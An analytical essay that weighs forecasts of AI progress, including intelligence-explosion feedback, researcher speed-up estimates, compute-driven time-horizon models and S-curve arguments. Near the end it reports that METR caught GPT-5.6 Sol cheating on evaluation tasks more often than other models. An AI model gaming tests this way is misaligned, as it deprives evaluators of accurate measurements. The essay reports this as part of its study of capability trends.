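*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives a reason to suspect that such figures are too high. They come from years when labs were rapidly adding compute, so some of the apparent software progress may have come from the extra chips. Most of the estimates also measure how efficiently labs train models, whereas the supply of automated researchers depends on how efficiently models run once trained.

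### Experiments need compute

The derivation assumed that doubling AI labor doubles the research done. But researchers have to test their ideas by training models, which requires chips that more thinking can't replace. If the number of chips is fixed, AI researchers may have to wait for them.

How much this matters depends on how well labor can substitute for compute. One common assumption is a Cobb-Douglas formula, which multiplies inputs raised to fixed powers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses

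algorithmic progress = labor^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

with labor and compute measured relative to their normal levels. Doubling labor alone then speeds up algorithmic progress by 46%. In the feedback loop, effort now grows in proportion to S^0.55, so the exponent in the equation falls from r to 0.55r. Acceleration with fixed compute needs r above 1.8, and only the language-model estimate in the table has a central value that high.

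The bottleneck is more severe if labor and compute are harder to substitute. Suppose the rate of progress is 1/(0.5/labor + 0.5/compute), which weights the two equally. If both start at 1 and compute stays fixed, even infinitely many AI researchers only double the rate. Estimates of substitutability range from almost none to a lot, so it is unclear which formula is more accurate.

Labs could also get more out of each chip. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* suggests that AI researchers could learn more from small experiments and use software progress to reduce the compute each experiment needs. They might also switch to less compute-intensive methods, or find some improvements without experiments. If the compute needed per experiment falls as fast as the cost of AI labor, fixed hardware is a much weaker constraint.

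### Cotra's calculation of researcher speed-up

In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's capability progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, asked how much faster researchers would have to work for that to be true. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.)

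Cotra starts from effective compute, the product of training compute and algorithmic progress. If algorithms normally provide a share *a* of progress and compute provides the rest, speeding up algorithms by a factor *x* speeds up the total by a factor of *ax* + (1 − *a*). Doubling the total rate therefore requires *x* = 1 + 1/*a*. If algorithms provide two thirds of progress, they have to advance 2.5 times as fast, and if they provide half, three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the acceleration and AI's share of it.

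Cotra assumes that labor and experiment compute matter equally, which gives each an exponent of 0.5. To produce the gain in algorithms without more compute, labor must then rise by the square of that gain, or 4 to 9 times.

That is enough to double the speed of progress at the start. Researchers then use up the easy ideas faster, so total effort also has to grow faster to maintain the new pace. Hiring continues at about the old rate, so the extra effort has to come from AI. Cotra therefore guesses that the speed-up is now about 10 times, and notes that Anthropic staff informally report about 12.

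Cotra uses "tenfold speed-up" to mean that researchers do everything ten times faster, as if they had ten days for each day that passes outside. This is worth much more than a staff ten times as large, because ten people get in each other's way and have to wait for each other's results. If such a speed-up keeps feeding back into better models, Cotra's naive extrapolation is that superintelligence arrives within a year.

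### How well the assumptions hold up

The calculation is very sensitive to the exponent on labor. Redwood Research's best guess is 0.55, but it considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table shows how much faster researchers must work to double overall progress, without accounting for ideas getting harder to find.

| Exponent on labor | If algorithms provide 2/3 of progress | If algorithms provide 1/2 of progress |
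|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21 times | 39 times |
| 0.5 | 6.3 times | 9 times |
| 0.55 | 5.3 times | 7.4 times |
| 0.7 | 3.7 times | 4.8 times |

Cotra's range is in the middle of the table, but the data are also consistent with much higher and somewhat lower figures. A high figure could mean that AI has sped up researchers enormously, or it could be a reason to doubt that labor caused the acceleration.

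The assumption that experiment compute stayed on its old trend looks weaker. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a lab whose researchers become more productive should give them more compute. Under Redwood Research's formula, doubling experiment compute makes algorithmic progress 2^0.45, or 1.37, times as fast and overall progress 1.24 times as fast, without any help from AI. If labor and experiment compute rise together, each needs to reach only 2.5 times its normal level to double the pace of overall progress. Tadepalli's later article, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), estimates that accounting for the extra compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

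One could reply that AI still caused the extra spending on compute. But if progress needs more chips at every step, the feedback can't run faster than the lab can obtain them. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but as Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out, Anthropic redacted the analysis. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.)

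The staff reports of a 12-fold speed-up are weak support for Cotra's figure. They come from informal Slack polls in which people used emoji reactions to indicate how much AI had sped up their own work. Redwood Research notes that a reported speed-up could mean several things. Researchers might need four times as long to redo last week's tasks without AI, but some of those tasks may be ones they wouldn't have bothered to do without it. Their lab would then have gained much less than one whose staff do everything four times faster. When Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain from an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Redwood Research guessed that the general speed-up was only about 1.55-fold.

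A harder test is to ask how much compute researchers would give up to keep their AI tools. Suppose AI makes researchers X times faster, and a lab would accept keeping only a fraction K of its experiment compute in return. Under Redwood Research's formula, X^0.55 × K^0.45 = 1. If X is 7, then K is 0.09, so the lab would give up as much as 91% of its experiment compute to keep its AI. Tadepalli thinks Anthropic's researchers would reject that trade. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, and the median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's compute to use the best current models instead of GPT-5.2. That implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times, and overall progress about 10% faster.

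This comparison understates the total benefit of AI because GPT-5.2 was already a useful research assistant. It also comes from a different lab. Still, an extra 1.3 is far below 10.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a more direct measurement from a pilot experiment, which randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make a program for training models run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Like OpenAI's survey, the experiment compared two AI models, so it doesn't show how much faster people work with AI than without it. The task also had a clear goal and a number to improve, and AI may help less with choosing which ideas are worth testing.

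Cotra's arithmetic is correct, and it makes the important point that doubling progress is a much bigger effect than doubling researchers' speed. But a tenfold speed-up follows only if experiment compute contributed little to progress, and what researchers would give up in exchange for AI suggests a much smaller speed-up.

### Efficiency and capability

Tadepalli's paper is mainly about another problem with using a single r. A single r treats AI labor as one quantity, which implies that enough copies of a weak model could replace a strong researcher. By the same logic, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and divides AI progress into two parts.

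Efficiency is how much research a unit of compute produces on tasks that AI can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Each has its own return to research effort, and the smaller return determines whether growth accelerates in the long run.

If only efficiency improves, AI gets very fast at the tasks it can do, but the tasks people still have to do limit research. In Tadepalli's main calibration, unlimited AI labor would raise research output about sixfold if AI could do half of all research tasks, and about 370-fold if it could do 90% of them. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of work, but the same chips have to cover all of them. An explosion requires the returns to both efficiency and capability to be above 1.

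Tadepalli estimates the efficiency return at 1.07 by dividing efficiency growth of 0.92 a year by research staff growth of 0.86, both at continuous rates. The capability return is harder to estimate because nobody has a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer, then uses the human completion times of 96 METR tasks to estimate that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. Tadepalli counts only 46% of horizon growth because the rest came from training compute. The resulting capability return is 3.45, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle.

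Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence.

| Returns above 1 | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

The 49% figure depends on the chosen ranges, and Tadepalli warns against treating it as the probability of an explosion. More usefully, the paper finds that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than knowing all the other inputs together. Published estimates of that rate range from about 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year.

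The capability estimate looks less secure than 3.45 suggests. METR chose its tasks to test AI agents, and their mix of lengths may differ from that of a lab's work. Tadepalli also leaves out experiment compute. If we add it with Redwood Research's exponents, and assume that it grew 3.3-fold a year and then stops growing, the efficiency return falls from 1.07 to about 0.5. The return would be higher if better software also reduced the compute that experiments need. In the other direction, the model rules out complete automation of research, and it treats an AI with better judgment than any human researcher as merely a more efficient one.

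### The AI Futures Project's forecast

The AI Futures Project's more detailed simulation, the AI Futures Model, combines human and AI labor with compute and tracks how automation changes the pace of research. The project's main milestone used to be the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

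The August update by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added a simpler method. If AI makes programmers u times as fast, the extra speed is u − 1, which the method assumes grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that u was 2, that u − 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a u of 20. For u − 1 to grow from 1 to 19 would take about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

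METR's assessment then led forecasters to shorten their timelines sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of this happening by November 2026 below 4%. They now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. A company with such an AI would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

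They reached the 2027 date by several routes:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of how much research Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
| Extrapolation of the labor speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |

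The model's date moves later when the forecasters also require a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, because growth is then slower than in most runs that reach 1.7 by November. The agreement among the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all draw on recent data from AI companies, much of it from Anthropic, and two depend on the 1.7-fold estimate or on staff reports. If extra experiment compute explains much of the acceleration, the 1.7 is too high and the model's February date loses most of its support. The straight-line extrapolation would be less affected, because it assumes only that the recent pace continues, whatever caused it.

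The forecast for white-collar work depends on a further step, from automated AI research to AI that outperforms experts in every field. Tadepalli notes that METR's assessment covers only the automation of AI research, so it is no evidence that this step will be quick. People who expect the step to be slow argue that it depends on things outside AI research, such as collecting data in other fields. Tadepalli finds this kind of bottleneck plausible but doesn't take a side. AI researchers can run their experiments on computers and measure many of the results automatically. To outperform experts in law, medicine and management, AI may need data that a lab has to collect from the outside world, and faster AI research would not necessarily speed up that collection.

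## The view that capability only follows the growth of compute and other inputs

AI capability may have grown exponentially only because its inputs did. Labs have bought more chips, hired more researchers and paid for more data every year, and models have improved accordingly. In the savings example, all the growth would come from the grandmother's deposits and none from interest. Progress would then slow soon after spending does, however capable the models are by then.

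### Equal steps at multiplying cost

The philosopher Toby Ord argues from scaling laws that AI improves impressively per year but poorly per unit of resources. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, it published a chart of accuracy on a school mathematics competition. The points rise in a straight line, but the compute axis is logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying compute by the same factor. GPT-3 and GPT-4 were each clearly better than the model before, but each used about 70 times as much training compute. Progress looked fast because labs multiplied their compute about fourfold a year, which Ord counts as an increase in resources used.

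Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for each step without changing this pattern. Suppose one step in quality takes 70 times as much effective compute. If compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms don't improve, a step takes ln 70/ln 4, or 3.1 years. If algorithms also cut the compute needed to a third each year, effective compute grows 12-fold a year and a step takes 1.7 years, but the next step still needs another factor of 70. In Ord's terms, algorithmic progress lowers the constant in the formula for required compute but doesn't change the formula's shape.

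If compute then stopped growing but algorithms kept improving at the same rate, a step would take 3.9 years. Algorithmic progress might slow, however, because researchers need compute to find better algorithms.

### From compute growth to horizon growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, build that dependence into a model of METR's time horizon. Let H be the horizon, T the compute a lab uses for training, E the compute it uses for experiments, and A the gain from algorithmic progress. The model has two equations:

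H = F(A × T)

dA/dt = kA^(1−β)E^λ

In the first equation, the horizon depends only on effective compute, through an unknown function F. In the second, experiments improve algorithms. λ measures how much more research extra compute makes possible, k is a constant, and β now measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Write g for a growth rate, so that g_H is the growth rate of the horizon. Differentiating the first equation gives

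g_H = γ(g_T + g_A)

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%.

Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate g_A = kE^λ/A^β. If algorithms improve too fast for the available experiments, A^β outgrows E^λ and g_A falls. If they improve too slowly, g_A rises. It settles where A^β and E^λ grow equally fast, which means g_A = (λ/β)g_E. At recent rates of compute growth, half of any gap between g_A and this value closes within months.

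Finally, suppose a lab always divides its compute between training and experiments in the same proportion. Both then grow at the rate of its total research compute, g_R, and

g_H = γ(1 + λ/β)g_R

From 2019 to 2025, horizon growth (g_H) and compute growth (g_R) were both roughly constant, so γ must have been roughly constant too, which makes F a power law. If the power law continues to hold, horizon growth will stay proportional to compute growth, and halving compute growth would halve horizon growth.

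Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With these values, the horizon's continuous growth rate is 0.885 times that of research compute.

| Yearly growth in research compute | Yearly growth in horizon | Horizon doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3.4-fold | 6.8 months |
| 3-fold | 2.6-fold | 8.6 months |
| 2.5-fold | 2.3-fold | 10.3 months |
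| 2-fold | 1.8-fold | 13.6 months |

Fourfold growth in compute gives almost exactly the seven-month doubling time that METR found for 2019 to 2025.

### What the model leaves out

The derivation assumes that AI research feedback is absent, so it can't show that it is. In it, experiment compute is the only input to algorithmic progress, and adding AI researchers would change nothing. The paper acknowledges that this assumption is contestable and that the forecasts hold only until such feedback takes over, if it ever does.

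An appendix adds human researchers as an input to algorithmic research, with two thirds of the weight. If their number grows 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But if AI does some of the research, the supply of labor depends on capability, which brings back the feedback loop.

The two constant trends are also weak evidence about cause, because any other quantity that grew at a steady rate in those years would have the same relationship with the horizon. A better test varies compute while keeping algorithms fixed. Whitfill and colleagues attempted this with two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size but share nearly the same training methods.

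They mostly inferred the models' horizons from other benchmarks, but they ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, less carefully than METR normally does. If F is a power law, the logarithm of the horizon should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, at the same slope in both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups of results. Meta trained all its Llama sizes on the same text, which uses compute inefficiently at some sizes. Correcting for this raised the figure to 95%.

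The slope is 0.454, as given above, so doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times as much effective compute. However, the points level off slightly at the top, and a curve with diminishing returns explains 97% of the variation. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the evidence decisive. It covers only two families and about four orders of magnitude in compute.

### A forecast with less compute

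Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, in which spending roughly follows the old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. The model then projects a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and a seven-year delay for the same horizon at 80% reliability.

The more distant milestone is delayed more because more of the remaining growth happens after the slowdown. If the doubling time rises from 7 months to 14 in 2028, a milestone that the old trend placed one year after the slowdown arrives one year late, and one placed five years after it arrives five years late. Diminishing returns lengthen the delays. With the curved fit, even a one-week horizon at 50% arrives seven years late instead of two.

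That last forecast has already failed if GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about a work week. The main forecast depends on a slowdown that hasn't happened yet, but the model can be checked against recent growth in compute.

### Chip sales and lab spending

The supply of new AI chips is growing more slowly than it did at the start of the boom. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips, called Rubin.

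These figures describe new sales, while labs train on everything they have installed. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the installed total has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If new sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total's growth rate will move towards that. It is already close, as Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that total computing power grew 2.6-fold in the latest year, although the capacity to run AI agents grew much faster.

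The leading labs' compute has so far grown faster than the world's supply. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the leading labs together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, so they can keep taking a larger share for a few years. If a lab had a tenth of the world's compute and grew its compute fourfold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, it would have all of it in about five years. Before then, its growth would have to slow towards the growth rate of chip production. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, Whitfill and colleagues' model predicts that the time horizon will double every ten months.

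The source of the money is a problem for the strict version of this view. Epoch AI attributes the labs' growing share partly to their revenue from selling models. Ord also allows that revenue from each generation of models might fund the next. In this loop through sales, capability compounds even if no AI ever helps with research.

### Faster progress without faster compute growth

Horizons have recently grown faster than the model predicts. METR's November figure of about 110 days per doubling amounts to tenfold growth a year. Under the model, that would require research compute to grow about 13.5-fold, but Anthropic's spending grew fourfold. Computing power grows faster than spending as chips get cheaper, and a lab can shift compute from customers to research, but both changes would have to be large to close the gap.

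On this view, it is easier to explain the Epoch index's acceleration in 2024 and the 40% acceleration that Epoch AI found in METR's horizon in October of that year. Growth in chip sales was slowing by then, but labs may have trained the models behind both accelerations on chips from the 2023 surge. A lag of about a year can't also explain rapid growth in 2026.

The compute used in OpenAI's largest training runs also grew more slowly as the horizon grew faster. Ord puts GPT-3 at 3 × 10^23 operations and GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25, an increase of about 4.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is about 9.4 × 10^26, as reported by Our World in Data. That is 47 times as much as GPT-4 after three and a half years, or about threefold growth a year. Total research compute may have grown faster than individual runs, so the slowdown is stronger evidence against explanations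 based on training compute than against Whitfill and colleagues' model.

Anthropic's disclosures in December 2026 make training compute look even less important. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that most Claude models released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that pushed the frontier. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities, and that a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in any run. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that, since the statement covers only most Claude models, the largest ones may have used more. The figure includes reinforcement learning, so it doesn't leave out a large second stage of training.

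Kaplan still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because labs need large amounts of it to run experiments and generate synthetic data. Capability could therefore still follow inputs if compute also drives better algorithms. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, algorithms provide 49% of the growth in effective compute, and experiment compute causes all of the improvement in algorithms. A larger share for algorithms would also fit the model, as long as they improved because labs ran more experiments.

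IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, thinks progress may keep speeding up as AI takes over more algorithm research, even if training runs don't get much bigger. But Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration so far.

### How researchers estimate algorithmic progress

Researchers infer algorithmic progress from how much less compute a newer model needs to match an older one, and they mostly use one of two methods.

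One method is to pick a capability level, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and fit a line through them. With few models, the line can give an absurd rate. Epoch AI's newsletter gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two models would imply a fivefold gain in compute efficiency each month, or a 244-million-fold gain each year.

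The other method is to fit an equation to many models at once, such as

capability = a × ln(compute) + b × year

Here b is the yearly gain at fixed compute. A lab that kept its old algorithms would have to multiply its compute by e^(b/a) to get the same gain. Ho and colleagues combined their index with training-compute estimates and found that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year.

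Rearranging the equation in Whitfill and colleagues' model gives g_A = g_H/γ − g_T. If the horizon grows 3.4-fold a year (g_H) and training compute grows 4.3-fold (g_T), which is Our World in Data's figure for notable models since 2010, then g_A is 2.70 − 1.46 = 1.24, or 3.4-fold a year. The paper's own data give 3.5-fold.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates algorithmic progress from prices instead of training compute. The price of a given level of benchmark performance fell five- to tenfold a year. The paper attributes about threefold a year to better algorithms, after restricting the data to open models to limit the effect of changing profit margins and adjusting for falling hardware prices. This estimate measures efficiency gains in running models, which may differ from the gains in training them.

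| Data and method | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| METR time horizon | 3.5-fold | 2 to 37 |
| Epoch index, main method | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Epoch index, direct comparison of models | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
| Epoch index, ordinary regression | 20-fold | 7 to 40 |
| Prices of open models | 3-fold | none given |

### Why the estimates differ

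Much of the spread comes from uncertainty about what compute alone would have achieved. In the subtraction above, the estimate is 3.4-fold when γ is 0.454, 7.7-fold when it is 0.35, and 1.8-fold when it is 0.6. Data that might settle γ are scarce because labs keep their training compute secret. About half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute figure, including many of the newest.

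The equation with a single yearly gain also assumes that all labs have equally good methods at any given time. If the labs with the most compute also have the best methods, the fit attributes some of the gain from methods to compute. If labs with poor methods compensate with more compute, the fit attributes too little of the gain to compute. Epoch AI's newsletter acknowledges that the true growth rate could therefore be up to nine times lower than the estimate in one of its author's papers.

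Some estimates measure how quickly other developers catch up with the frontier, which can be faster than the frontier itself advances. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits a line through the models that reached each capability level with the least compute so far, and estimates that the compute required fell 16- to 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025. A reply to the LessWrong version objects that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, produce most of the effect. Their developers had used enormous compute to make up for weaker methods, so later models could easily match them with less. Distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, also makes catching up easier. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's performance with 3% of its training compute, but training it required the original model.

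The gain from an algorithm can also depend on how much compute a lab has. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, as described in Epoch AI's newsletter, compared a modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating the trend to 10^23 operations gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold, although the experiments stopped at 10^18.

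This helps the input view because, if a few old inventions become more valuable at larger scale, some of what researchers measure as algorithmic progress really comes from buying more compute. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) replies that AI companies probably measure their algorithmic gains every few months. Compute changes little in that time, so it would hardly inflate their figures. The objection still applies to estimates that compare models many years apart.

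### How much comes from better data

Better algorithms, in the ordinary sense, don't seem to explain the highest estimates of algorithmic progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency had grown tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two designs are fairly similar. Epoch AI's newsletter suggests that most of the gain comes from better training data, and that "algorithmic progress" is therefore a slightly misleading name.

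Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested this on small models. They took a public model recipe and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models with combinations from different years, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 operations, better data made training 12 times as efficient over the whole period, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Data therefore account for about two thirds of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The two gains hardly depended on each other.

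Together they come to only 1.9-fold a year, well below most of the estimates above. The experiment leaves out reinforcement learning and the labs' private methods, and its runs were about ten million times smaller than a run of 10^26 operations. Patel and Han also suspect that data quality matters more for small models, which have less room for useless text. At large scale, better model designs may help mainly by making huge training runs possible, which a test at a small, fixed budget can't measure.

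If data drives much of the progress, the input view has to count it as an input. Labs buy data as they buy chips, and Epoch AI's newsletter reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on it. But the same spending may not keep producing the same improvement. Patel and Han point out that labs can only filter a fixed internet so much, though Patel and Han did not test how far synthetic data can replace it. They also cite Ryan Greenblatt's observation that much of the work of improving data is training models on different text and checking which text gives better results. AI systems could run such tests themselves, in which case better models would produce better training data for their successors.

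## The view that growth is an S-curve that will level off

People who expect an S-curve think that limits such as the supply of good training text, chips, electricity and money will eventually bring AI progress close to a stop. In their view, steep growth so far is no evidence against this, because an S-curve is also steep at first. An epidemic, for example, grows exponentially while almost everyone can still catch the disease, then slows as it runs out of people to infect.

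Ge, Bastani and Bastani make the fullest case for this view in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026). They argue that METR's own data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. A later conference version has a more definite title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

### One S-curve, then two

Ge and colleagues used METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They first fitted a single S-curve:

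h = γσ(δ₁d + δ₂)

Here h is the horizon, d is the model's release date, σ is the logistic function and γ is the ceiling. The parameters δ₁ and δ₂ set how steep the curve is and when it rises. The curve is steepest at its inflection point, where the horizon is half the ceiling. METR had reported that an S-curve fitted to its data would have an inflection point far in the future, but Ge and colleagues' fit put it on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

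Their second model tries to explain why growth looked exponential for so long. Labs first improved models by adding data and parameters, until further scaling became too expensive and this "base" capability slowed down. From late 2024, labs also trained reasoning models. New technologies often improve quickly at first, so reasoning could keep overall growth going. The formula is

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

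where b is base capability and r is reasoning capability, each an S-curve over time. γ₁ sets the scale and γ₂ sets how much reasoning adds. For models without reasoning training, the bracket equals 1. Ge and colleagues multiply the two parts because reasoning depends on a strong base model. Their fit puts the inflection point of base capability on 21 November 2024 and that of reasoning on 6 June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

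The growth rate of a product is the sum of its factors' growth rates, so one factor can speed up as another slows. The logistic curve σ(x) grows at a rate of 1 − σ(x), which is almost 1 early on, one half at the inflection point and almost 0 later. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of k such curves, with evenly spaced inflection points, first grows like e^(kx) and levels off after the last inflection. With three widely spaced curves, the growth rate falls from about 3 to 2, then 1, then 0.

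The theorem therefore describes growth that keeps slowing, whereas METR's horizons sped up around 2024. The fitted model can speed up because its reasoning term adds nothing until the first reasoning models appear. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures, and reasoning models seemed to drive it.

### How well the curves fit

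Ge and colleagues compared the curves by their mean squared error, the average squared gap between a curve and METR's horizons. Its square root is a typical error in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning as S-curves | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Base and reasoning as flexible curves | 512 | 23 minutes |
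| Base and reasoning as exponentials | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

This result is weaker evidence for the S-curve than it looks, because squared errors in minutes give the early models almost no weight. If a curve misses GPT-4's horizon of about 4 minutes by 50%, the squared error is 4. If it misses GPT-5's 137 minutes by 10%, the squared error is 188. The single S-curve was fitted to minimize this error, so it mostly follows the models from late 2024 onwards, whose horizons rose in roughly a straight line, as the middle of an S-curve does.

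METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, so a 10% error counts the same for every model. Its curve was therefore bound to do worse when errors were measured in minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair, that their own curves have more parameters than METR's, and that they tested every curve on the same data they used to fit it.

The model with two exponentials, in the last row, could have matched METR's error of 340, because it reduces to a single exponential like METR's if reasoning adds almost nothing. Its error was 2,875 because Ge and colleagues fitted it to AI models' successes and failures on individual tasks instead of to the horizons. Since the fitting method affects the error this much, the table is weak evidence that S-curves describe the data better.

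### What happened to the forecasts

The single S-curve was the first forecast to fail. Its inflection point is 6 June 2025, and an S-curve can only double after its inflection point, so its ceiling is twice its level on that date. METR's estimates at the time, as tdo lists them, were 92 minutes for o3, released in April, and 110 minutes for Grok 4, released in July, so the ceiling must be near 200 minutes, or a little over three hours. METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart on 19 December 2025 with a horizon of about five hours, so the forecast was already wrong when Ge and colleagues published it in February 2026.

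The two-part model allowed more growth. Kwa and colleagues' trend line reaches one working month in mid-2029, which implies about five hours in mid-2026, when the two-part curve should still be close to the trend line. By then, base capability is past half of its ceiling and reasoning is at half of its ceiling, so each can at most double, which keeps the combined horizon below about 20 hours.

| Model | METR's estimate published | 50% horizon |
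|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | no reliable estimate |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about 40 hours |

GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about twice the two-part model's maximum. The margin is uncertain because METR changed its tasks in the meantime and estimated most of the human times for the new ones, but both forecasts of a plateau still failed.

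It is harder to tell whether growth slowed after June 2026. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol that month and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. According to R&D World, the horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded those runs, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these figures reliable. The Epoch index, however, kept rising, from 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 166 for GPT-6 Astra, released about three months later (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

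Base capability doesn't seem to have levelled off either. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested the model on tasks it had to do without writing out its reasoning (its chain of thought, or CoT). The model's time horizon on these tasks was probably 15 to 40 minutes. The testers' median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, had been that such horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028. The estimate is rough because the test was almost too easy for GPT-6 Astra, and reasoning training may also help a model when it can't write anything down. But OpenAI's pretraining loss also began to fall faster in early 2026, which is hard to reconcile with base capability having passed its inflection point in 2024.

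### Why early data can't locate the ceiling

Ge and colleagues said they aimed to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own. They have a point, because data from the early part of an S-curve are almost useless for estimating its ceiling.

Suppose the time horizon starts at one minute and initially doubles every seven months. The table compares a ceiling of 1,000 minutes (about two working days), a ceiling of 10,000 minutes (one working month) and no ceiling.

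| Months | Ceiling of 1,000 minutes | Ceiling of 10,000 minutes | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 28 | 15.8 | 16.0 | 16 |
| 42 | 60 | 64 | 64 |
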